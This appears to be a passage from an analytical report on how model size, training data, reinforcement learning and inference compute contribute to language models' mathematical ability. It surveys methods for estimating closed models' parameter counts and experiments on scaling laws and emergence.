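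Speed depends on architecture as well as size. Epoch AI's *Long context latency scaling GPT vs Claude* measured how long models took to begin answering prompts of different lengths. For two versions of GPT-5.6, the delay grew faster than prompt length, while the Claude models behaved very differently. An analyst comparing their speeds on long prompts could therefore mistake a difference in architecture for a difference in size.

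### Estimating size from server memory

Nesov starts from the hardware a model runs on. To generate text, the chips must repeatedly read the model's parameters and the stored context of each conversation, so their memory capacity and reading speed limit how large a usable model can be.

Suppose a developer wants 80 tokens per second for each user, and each pass through the model yields three tokens because the system guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together. Each pass can then take 37.5 milliseconds. A GB200 rack needs 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory. If half of that memory holds parameters, reading them takes 12 milliseconds per rack, and reading the stored context takes another 12 milliseconds in total, however many racks the model is spread across. Two racks need 36 milliseconds, which is just fast enough, but three need 48, which is too slow. Two racks have 14 terabytes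 for parameters, enough for at most about 28 trillion at half a byte each.

This is only a ceiling, because the developer also needs enough compute to train the model. Nesov assumed a pretraining run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, with an eighth of the parameters active and 120 training tokens per active parameter:

C = 6 × N × 120N = 720N²

N is then about 1.3 trillion active parameters, or roughly 10 trillion in total. He linked these figures to Mythos 5.

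Kaplan's disclosure about Claude's training compute undermines the assumption behind that estimate. With the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Nesov assumed for Fable 5 in his reply to backslashN, the same formula gives about 0.65 trillion active parameters and 5 trillion total. With the same compute and 60 tokens per parameter, the ratio he now assumes for the Opus 4 models, it gives 0.9 trillion active and 7 trillion total. If the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP includes reinforcement learning, both results would be lower.

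The share of active parameters is also a guess. Many recent open-weight models activate 3–5% of their parameters, far less than an eighth. If Fable 5 activates one in thirty and was trained on the 240 tokens per active parameter that Nesov considers best for such a model, the same compute gives 0.46 trillion active parameters and about 14 trillion in total. Nesov thinks Chinese developers activate so few partly because they lack the compute to train models with more. If so, their choices are a poor guide to Anthropic's. Developers can also exceed the memory ceiling at some loss of efficiency, as DeepSeek did by spreading V3's experts across many small servers.

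### Estimating size from what a model remembers

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes a way to estimate a closed model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. A model can't work out by reasoning the year in which an obscure museum opened. It has to store that fact, and experiments suggest that models store only about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, many of which ask for founding dates or for the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li tested 93 open-weight models of known size and found that accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The line fitted to these results converts a closed model's score into an estimated parameter count.

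GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Claude Fable 5 answered 80.5% correctly, which corresponds to 3.5 trillion, with a range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. These are estimates of total size, because total parameters predicted the scores of mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters did. A difference of one percentage point in the score changes the estimate by about 16%. Only two of the models used to fit the line had more than about a trillion parameters.

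Small scoring choices can therefore change the estimates greatly. The first version of Li's work put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. It subtracted points for wrong answers but didn't let a model's score on any tier fall below zero. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more often, so accuracy appeared to rise more slowly with size. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a re-analysis on LessWrong, removed that floor and 131 ambiguous or wrong questions, and the estimate fell to 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism, replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and dropped the penalty in the revised version.

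Refusals also distort the estimates. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at 1.3 trillion parameters, Opus 4.7 at 538 billion and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to later models refusing to answer more often, not to the models getting smaller.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates model size from how well models remember famous texts instead of obscure facts. Nikolić gave models short fragments from 37 works, including *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution, and asked for the next word. For 19 dense models of known size, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. For mixture-of-experts models, he claims only a lower bound. His bounds for 16 such models ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. His bound for Claude Opus 4.6 is 433 billion parameters. If that bound is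 also between 11% and 86% of the true size, the model has 0.5 to 3.9 trillion parameters.

### How far the estimates disagree

All the figures in this table are estimates of total parameters. Li's are from the revised version, with 90% ranges in parentheses.

| Model | Price or server memory | Rare facts (Li) | Famous texts (Nikolić) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 trillion (Erdil) | 0.4 trillion (0.1–1.3), calculated from its score | At least 0.11 trillion |
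| GPT-5 | 0.3–0.9 trillion (Nesov) | 2.0 trillion (0.6–6.3) | No estimate |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 3 trillion (Nesov, for Opus 4) | 1.6 trillion (0.5–5.1) | At least 0.43 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | Similar to Opus 4 (Nesov) | 4.7 trillion (1.5–15.1) | No estimate |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 10 trillion (Nesov); 5–14 trillion with his later compute figure | 3.5 trillion (1.1–11.2) | No estimate |

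The two sources' central estimates typically differ by a factor of two to four, and neither is consistently higher. The estimates are precise enough to distinguish a 200-billion-parameter model from a 5-trillion-parameter one, but not to determine whether a new model is three times as large as the last.

The two memory tests can disagree about which models are similar in size. Li's scores imply that GPT-4.1 has 2.2 trillion parameters, more than five times as many as they imply for GPT-4o. Nikolić's point estimates for the two are almost equal, and Nesov thinks OpenAI built both on the same pretrained model. If Nesov is right, GPT-4.1 scored higher on Li's test because of better training or fewer refusals, not because it is much larger.

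### What size contributes to mathematics

Developers can change total parameters, active parameters and training compute separately, and the two parameter counts plausibly help with different parts of mathematics. Total parameters mainly determine how much knowledge a model can store. Mathematics requires definitions, theorems and techniques, some of them from papers that few people have read. Li found that the number of obscure facts that open-weight models of a given size could recall barely changed between 2023 and 2026, and this result held in every check in the re-analysis. Small models improved greatly at reasoning over the same period. Reasoning before answering raised models' scores on Li's questions by only 2.3 points on average, and gave no benefit on the most obscure ones. Better methods can therefore improve mathematical reasoning without a larger model, but a model can use a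 little-known lemma only if it has stored the lemma, looks it up or proves it again.

Active parameters determine how much computation goes into each token. They are spread over a series of layers (78 in MAI-Thinking-1). Each token passes through the layers in turn, so a model can do only a limited number of consecutive steps before it outputs a token. A larger model can do more within each step. A smaller model can take more steps by writing intermediate results in a chain of thought.

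Models with fewer active parameters also need less compute for long reasoning. A million tokens take about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations for MAI-Thinking-1 and 2.6 × 10¹⁸ for a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters, or 37 times as many. With the same inference compute, MAI-Thinking-1 could make 37 attempts at a proof for every one by the larger model. Erdil still expects larger models to gain more as the inference budget grows, because small ones may lose track of a long argument or miss patterns needed to solve a hard problem. But he guesses that models with 1–10 trillion parameters, given more time to reason, will be better value for most customers than models with 100 trillion.

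### The models behind the 2026 results

OpenAI's base model probably grew in 2026. Li's estimates rise from 1.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.4 to 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI doubled its input price between the two, from $2.50 to $5 per million tokens. A fourfold increase in parameters would pass the threefold threshold for a large increase in size. But the estimate for GPT-5.5 is only 2.4 times Li's estimate of 2.0 trillion for the original GPT-5, which is below the threshold.

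Anthropic's growth in model size is just as close to the threshold. Fable 5 costs twice as much per token as Opus 4.6 and is 2.2 times as large by Li's estimates. Nesov's range of 5 to 14 trillion parameters is 1.7 to 4.7 times the size of Opus 4, which has about 3 trillion. Both companies' leading models have probably at least doubled in size since 2025, but the evidence doesn't show whether they have tripled.

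OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed the total or active parameters of any of these models, or how many tokens they used for pretraining. OpenAI has not given a size for its later GPT-6 models either. Outsiders don't know for certain which releases share a pretrained model, so they can't always tell whether an improvement came with any new parameters. Estimates based on price, speed or memory tests require a model that the public can use, so if a laboratory proves a theorem with an internal model, outsiders can only guess the model's size from the hardware the company owns.

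## Experiments on pretraining scale and mathematics

Outsiders know little about the leading models, so the clearest tests of scale use smaller ones, in which researchers can change the size, data or compute while keeping the rest of the training setup fixed.

### The MATH benchmark and Minerva

An experiment in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) suggested that no practical increase in size would make language models good at competition mathematics. The paper introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. Each problem has a short final answer, and a model gets credit only if its answer matches. As a rough human comparison, a student who disliked mathematics solved 8 of 20 sampled problems, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

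The models did far worse. GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion. The fifteenfold increase in parameters added 1.5 percentage points, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, getting from 6.9% to 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, which gives the paper's figure of about 10³⁵ parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues called this impractical and concluded that large gains would need new algorithms.

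"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" also suggested that training on mathematics exercises could partly substitute for a larger model. A 0.1-billion-parameter GPT-2 trained on the paper's set of over 5 million exercises did about as well on MATH as a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had not been trained on them. The exercises therefore helped about as much as a roughly 130-fold increase in parameters, although both models still failed about 95% of the problems. Writing out a solution before answering did not help yet, and lowered the largest GPT-2's score from 6.9% to 5.3%, perhaps because an early mistake made the later steps wrong too.

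Google passed 40% the following year with Minerva. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, took three sizes of Google's PaLM and continued training them on web pages containing formulas and on scientific papers. These are the scores on MATH:

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
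| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Increasing model size alone improved scores little. The GPT-2 trend line gives about 10% for a model with 540 billion parameters, and PaLM, with that many parameters, scored 8.8%. The extrapolation was therefore roughly right about the effect of size, and it failed because Google also changed the method.

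The extra mathematical training raised the largest model's score from 8.8% to 33.6%. This training used 26 billion tokens, or about 8 × 10²² FLOP, which is 3% of PaLM's original training compute. Majority voting added another 17 points. The model wrote 64 solutions to each problem (256 for the smaller models) and submitted the most common final answer. This works because wrong solutions tend to reach different answers, so the correct answer can be the most common even when most solutions are wrong.

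Minerva also wrote out its reasoning on every problem. The results don't isolate the effect of this, but it helps voting because each solution can reach the answer in a different way.

With voting, even the 62-billion-parameter model passed 40%, at less than 10⁻²⁴ times the extrapolated size. Its voting also used less than half the inference compute of the largest model's, if their solutions were equally long. Size still helped, especially with better data. Going from 8 to 540 billion parameters added 7 points to PaLM's score and nearly 20 to Minerva's, although the largest Minerva had the least extra training.

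The scores count only final answers. When Lewkowycz and colleagues checked a sample of the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions by hand, about 8% of those with correct answers contained faulty reasoning. For the hardest problems the figure was 30%.

### Predicting pass rates from training compute

Three model sizes are too few to fit a reliable curve. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) used the Pythia models, an open family of eight sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published intermediate versions of each model and the number of tokens each version was trained on, up to 300 billion, so outsiders can calculate the pretraining compute of every version.

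Schaeffer and colleagues tested eight versions of each model size on 128 problems from MATH and 128 from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. They planned at least 16,384 attempts at each problem, enough to detect success rates far below what an ordinary test can measure. Computing for the GSM8K attempts alone cost more than $112,000.

Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They fitted this formula:

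−log(pass@k) = E₀(k) + C₀(k) / C^α(k)

C is pretraining compute. E₀ is the part of the left side that more compute can't remove, C₀ sets the size of the rest, and α determines how fast the rest shrinks as compute grows. The left side is zero if a model solves every problem, 2.3 if it solves 10% and 4.6 if it solves 1%. The formula resembles the power law for pretraining loss, except that all three constants depend on the number of attempts.

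For the Pythia models, extra pretraining compute and extra attempts reinforced each other, because with more attempts the curve has a lower floor and falls faster as compute grows. On GSM8K, the floor falls from about 2 with one attempt to zero with about 100, and the exponent α rises from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.375 with 10,000. Ten times the compute therefore removes 24% of the part above the floor with one attempt, but 58% with 10,000. MATH is harder. Its exponent reaches 0.58, but its floor is still 0.45 after 10,000 attempts, which would limit the models to solving 64% of the problems.

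These floors are specific to one training recipe. On GSM8K, a floor of 2 means the single-attempt pass rate would level off at about 14% no matter how much compute went into pretraining. PaLM 540B, which was trained on different data, scored 56.5%.

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is correct. Minerva's 62-billion-parameter model got the right answer at least once in 256 attempts on 84.5% of MATH problems, but choosing the most common answer gave the right one on only 43.4%. Some of the 84.5% were lucky answers from bad reasoning, and Lewkowycz and colleagues put the share solved with correct reasoning above 68%. Pass@k matters more for formal proofs, because a checking program can find a single valid attempt among thousands.

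To test the formula as a forecast, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted it to models trained with less compute and predicted the pass rate of the one trained with the most, the 12-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens (2.16 × 10²² FLOP). With 1 or 100 attempts on GSM8K, the forecast was reliable if the models used for fitting included one with at least a hundredth of the target's compute. The error was then about 10% of −log(pass@k), so for a true pass rate of 2%, the forecast would fall between 1.4% and 3.0%. With 10,000 attempts, the models used for fitting had to include one with about a thirtieth of the target's compute.

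A tenfold increase in scale is well within this range, so a developer who keeps the recipe fixed should have a fair idea of how much the pretrained model's mathematics will improve. OpenAI similarly predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of coding problems in advance, using models trained with as little as about a thousandth of the compute. If a jump in mathematics surprises the model's developer, a change in the recipe is a more likely cause than pretraining scale.

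Separating compute into parameters and tokens fitted the existing models better but didn't clearly improve the forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted pass rates from the probability that a model assigns to a correct reference solution. These forecasts were about as accurate, but on GSM8K the fitted constants barely changed even when the models used for the fit had 100,000 times less compute than the target. Loss on worked solutions may therefore be a better early sign of mathematical ability than compute.

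The Pythia models are small and old. The largest used less than 1/4,000 of 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and none had reinforcement learning. It is unknown whether the same formula holds for frontier models on research-level problems.

### Why gradual improvement can look sudden

Although these curves are smooth, success on long problems can still rise abruptly. Suppose that a proof has L steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that one wrong step ruins the proof. If errors are independent, then

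P(correct proof) = p^L

For a proof with 50 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% lifts success from about 8% to about 61%. The effect is stronger for longer proofs:

| Steps in the proof | 90% per step | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | Almost 0% | 0.004% | 13% | 82% |

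Raising accuracy per step from 95% to 99% means making a fifth as many errors, which could take far more compute if it came from pretraining alone. With the exponents of 0.35 used earlier, a tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above its minimum. If the error rate per step fell in the same proportion, ten times the compute would lower it from 5% to 3.3%, and the success rate on the 50-step proof would rise from 8% to 18%. Lowering the error rate to 1% would take about 10,000 times the compute.

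That proportion is an assumption, and other changes can reduce errors with less compute. If a model learned to correct half of its mistakes, the error rate would fall from 5% to 2.5% and the success rate would rise to 28%, with no extra pretraining compute. A sudden rise in the number of solved problems is therefore weak evidence of a much larger training run.

Real proofs also differ from this simple model in that some steps are much harder than others. If a proof needs one idea that an AI finds once in a thousand attempts, the AI will succeed only 0.1% of the time even if it gets every other step right. More attempts would help, since a thousand independent attempts would find the idea 63% of the time.

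### Whether emergence lies in the model or the metric

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether sudden improvements are real changes in the models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives an example in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1% on a benchmark, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

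*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model's chance of getting each token right improves smoothly, its chance of getting all of them right rises steeply, for the same reason as in the 50-step proof.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only fully correct answers got credit, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. When the metric was how far each answer was from the correct one, the same answers improved steadily with model size. With more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language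 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text. Scores on GSM8K stayed near zero until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Scores on two broad exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, stayed at the level of guessing until the same point. For the exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually. The threshold remained, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't fully explain it. They didn't report this check for GSM8K, so such scoring could still explain the threshold in mathematics.

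The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), still changes abruptly when measured with a different metric. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergence as contested.

The choice of metric matters more for forecasting than for judging mathematics. One false step invalidates a proof, so all-or-nothing scoring is appropriate for a theorem, but developers can still use partial credit to see when a model is close to success.

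Du and colleagues also found that models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all followed the same curve of performance against loss, so a small model performed as well as a large one once it reached the same loss. A small model can reach that loss by training on more data, but more data can lower its loss only so far.

The scaling formula for loss roughly locates that point. With both exponents at 0.35, a model a third the size of a compute-optimal one can match its loss with about six times the tokens, which takes about twice the compute. A model less than about a seventh of the size can't match it even with unlimited data. A developer could therefore avoid a threefold increase in parameters with a moderate increase in compute, but couldn't avoid a tenfold one unless the recipe also improved.

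Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from the same argument and ask which tasks a small model fails to learn. They trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with new tasks, and varied how often each task appeared and how complex it was. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. In related experiments on simpler networks, small models briefly learned a rare task after seeing an example, then lost it as training on common tasks overwrote it. Larger models had enough spare capacity to retain it until the next example.

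Specialised research mathematics is plausibly both rare and complex in a pretraining corpus, which is a good reason to expect larger models to learn it better. But the disadvantage of small models depends on the data mixture, and a developer can make a rare subject common by adding more of it. Huang and colleagues also note that later training can teach a small model tasks it failed to learn in pretraining.

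### Better data against better models

Changing the data mixture is one part of algorithmic efficiency, and Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how large a part. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe, covering architecture, optimiser and training settings, and a public training dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and has more sophisticated filtering. Patel and Han then trained models with combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model.

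At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data raised scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute would have, and better model recipes as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If they multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, while training compute grew about fivefold a year.

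The split may be quite different for large models. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses a ten-millionth of the compute of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter most for small models, which have little spare capacity. A large model can train on lower-quality text and still learn what is useful in it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer who trains a large model for a long time would have to repeat the same documents many times, which lowers performance. Many improvements in model design make very large runs possible by keeping training stable or saving memory, and a small experiment barely measures that benefit.

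The experiment also didn't measure mathematics. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because models this small can do little else. Du and colleagues trained their smaller models with at least 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and those models still got almost nothing right on GSM8K.

Minerva is better evidence about mathematics, and it also suggests that data matters more than size. After its extra training, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva scored 14.1% on MATH with one solution per problem, while PaLM scored 8.8% with more than 60 times the parameters. But a developer can make this kind of gain only once, when it first adds mathematical text to a corpus that had little of it.

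Further gains from data may depend on synthetic text, since the supply of human writing is limited and filtering can improve it only so far. Patel and Han didn't test whether synthetic text can replace human writing. If it can, a developer could use large amounts of compute to generate and check worked mathematics before pretraining begins, and that would count as research compute rather than as part of the final run.

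## Experiments on reinforcement learning and inference compute

Pretraining exposes a model to many solved problems but gives it no practice at solving them. Reinforcement learning provides that practice, and extra inference compute lets the trained model work longer on each problem. Both can improve a model's mathematics without a new pretraining run, so the chance of a jump without much larger scale depends on how much improvement they can produce.

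### How reinforcement learning works on mathematics

While training MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI had the model write up to 128 solutions to each problem. A program compared the final answer in each solution with the known answer, using either SymPy, an algebra program that can recognise when two differently written expressions are equal, or another AI model as a judge. For programming problems, it ran the model's code on a set of tests. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one.

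The training algorithm then compares solutions to the same problem with one another. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives each solution an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 32 of 128 solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the tokens in correct solutions more likely and those in wrong solutions less likely, and limits how far one update can change the model. Nobody has to write an example solution. But every token in a correct solution gets the same advantage, even those in detours and harmless mistakes.

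If all 128 solutions are wrong, or all are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Microsoft therefore sampled 16 solutions to each problem first and dropped the problem if none was correct or more than 80% were. A problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts would pass this filter less than 2% of the time. This kind of reinforcement learning works on problems the model can already solve occasionally, which is one reason the quality of the pretrained model matters.

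Besides being easy to check, mathematics problems are plentiful and vary widely in difficulty. Microsoft collected more than 5 million problems, 58.5% of them in mathematics. Proof problems are harder to use. They originally made up a third of the collection, and Microsoft either rewrote them as questions with a checkable answer or dropped them, because judging a proof in ordinary language may require a stronger AI model. A proof in a formal language such as Lean doesn't need such a judge, but the model has to write in that language, and someone has to state the theorem correctly in it.

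### How performance rises with compute

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured the returns at different model sizes. They trained seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 500 others. Their test loss L is the share of those problems that a model gets wrong. It fell as a power law of the compute C used for reinforcement learning:

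log L = −k(N) log C + E(N)

k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

N is the number of parameters, E sets the starting level, and k determines how fast the loss falls. K is the limit k approaches in very large models. For the versions without instruction training, one fit gave K = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion. The second column of the table follows from those values.

| Parameters | Loss removed by ten times the compute | Problems solved after training |
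|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 10% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 20% | 54% |
| 72 billion | 23% | 61% |

Larger models started from a higher level and improved faster, but the advantage flattened beyond 32 billion parameters. At first, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter model at equal compute, because a smaller model gets more training steps from the same number of operations. A similar formula that used the number of training problems instead of compute fitted about equally well, with nearly the same constants. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did no measurable harm, so a developer can extend a training run without finding new problems at the same rate.

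The gains carried over to other mathematics tests, from grade-school problems to AIME, but scores on programming and science hardly moved, and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Other experiments found more transfer. Microsoft AI found that including science and mathematics problems in training improved its model's performance on long programming tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave a Qwen and a Gemma model the same mathematical training, and on many tasks outside mathematics the two models' scores moved in opposite directions. A jump in mathematics from reinforcement learning may therefore be largely confined to mathematics.

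A power law has no upper limit on improvement short of a perfect score. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, instead fitted a curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate, R₀ its starting value and A its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at 2, about the value they fitted for their own recipe, ScaleRL, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes nine times the compute, and any further compute can add only the remaining 10%.

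Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The ceiling, or the score at which performance levels off, depends on the training method. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, although the change mattered little for this model once the method included their other improvements. Allowing longer solutions also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. Changing the order of the problems mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who tests methods only in short runs may choose the wrong one.

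Even this run was small by frontier standards. At 5–20% utilisation, 100,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips come to roughly 0.5 to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or at most 0.2% of 10²⁶ FLOP. The ceilings found in this run apply to one model and one set of problems.

MAI-Thinking-1 showed no clear ceiling. Microsoft AI describes its progress as log-linear over thousands of steps, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of points. But during training, Microsoft raised the maximum length of a solution from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and after some crashes it trained a newer pretrained model on the old one's successful solutions and continued from there. The gains therefore came from better methods and better base models as well as more compute.

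A log-linear stretch also doesn't rule out a ceiling, because the middle of a levelling-off curve is nearly straight. Cheng and colleagues fitted both shapes to 200 steps of training and could often hardly tell them apart. When they continued to step 350, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and programming levelled off. A laboratory that sees steady gains may therefore be far from the ceiling or close to it.

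### Whether better base models gain more

Khatri and colleagues also applied ScaleRL to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' result for larger models, but neither comparison isolates the effect of size, since larger models are usually also pretrained with more compute.

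Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to vary pretraining and reinforcement learning separately. A chess program can judge every move, and small models can play reasonably well, so the experiments needed relatively little compute. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, a lower pretraining loss predicted a better result after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

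For a 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Starting reinforcement learning too early wasted compute on a weak model, while very long pretraining brought diminishing returns. In larger models, reinforcement learning hardly improved the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, and additional pretraining often helped more.

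Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore strengthen each other. A developer with a strong base model that has had little reinforcement learning can improve it a lot without making it larger. Repeating the same reinforcement learning on a better base model should bring a further gain, so an improvement that appears after reinforcement learning may still be partly due to pretraining.

### New ability or more reliable ability

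If reinforcement learning only makes existing ability more reliable, the pretrained model limits the mathematics that the finished model can do. If reinforcement learning creates new ability, a developer could go much further with the same pretrained model.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. They compared models' pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but given enough attempts the base models caught up or overtook them. They concluded that all the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models, and that training had made some useful paths disappear.

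A made-up test with two problems shows how the ranking can reverse. The base model solves each problem 5% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

In most of Cheng and colleagues' mathematics tests, training likewise improved results with one attempt but worsened them with 1,024. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training improved both results. Qwen's pass rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

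Allowing many attempts can also overstate the base model's ability. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Lucky guesses could therefore explain part of a base model's success on this test. Cheng and colleagues point to later work in which scoring the reasoning as well as the final answer changed the comparison.

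On 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies in the model's solutions to each question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This doesn't show that those strategies were new to the model, because a strategy that the base model uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

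In the chess experiment, Shen and colleagues could measure the probability of every move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning made the model choose correct moves that already had a high probability. On hard puzzles, it sometimes made the model choose correct moves that had previously had almost no probability, but it also reinforced some wrong moves. Khatri and colleagues say that ProRL, a 16,000-GPU-hour run on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

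Developers can also combine reinforcement learning with guidance from a teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave the model a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what it had learned. Results improved for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, whether they had one attempt at each problem or 256. The new reasoning came partly from the teacher, so this is evidence that the whole training stage can extend a model's abilities, but weaker evidence that rewards alone can.

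For someone trying to prove a theorem, a model's success rate matters more than whether its methods count as new. Raising the rate at which a method turns up from once in a million attempts to once in ten makes a nearly useless method practical. The base model does limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, because an answer-checking reward has nothing to reinforce on a problem that the base model practically never solves. Longer training, better-chosen problems and guidance can all move that limit.

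### Longer reasoning, more attempts and many agents

When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, it published a chart showing that the model's accuracy on AIME rose steadily with more inference compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford (2025) read from the chart that about 100 times the inference compute raised the score from 20% to 80%. Reinforcement learning helped make that possible. In one comparison, Ord found that reinforcement learning improved the model somewhat at a fixed length of reasoning, but that most of the gain came from enabling the model to make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long.

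The gain from sampling many solutions depends on how reliable the checker is. Suppose one proof in 1,000 is correct, and an AI judge accepts every correct proof but also 1% of the wrong ones. In 100,000 attempts, the judge would accept 100 correct proofs and 999 wrong ones, so only 9% of the accepted proofs would be correct. A formal proof checker would accept only the 100 correct ones.

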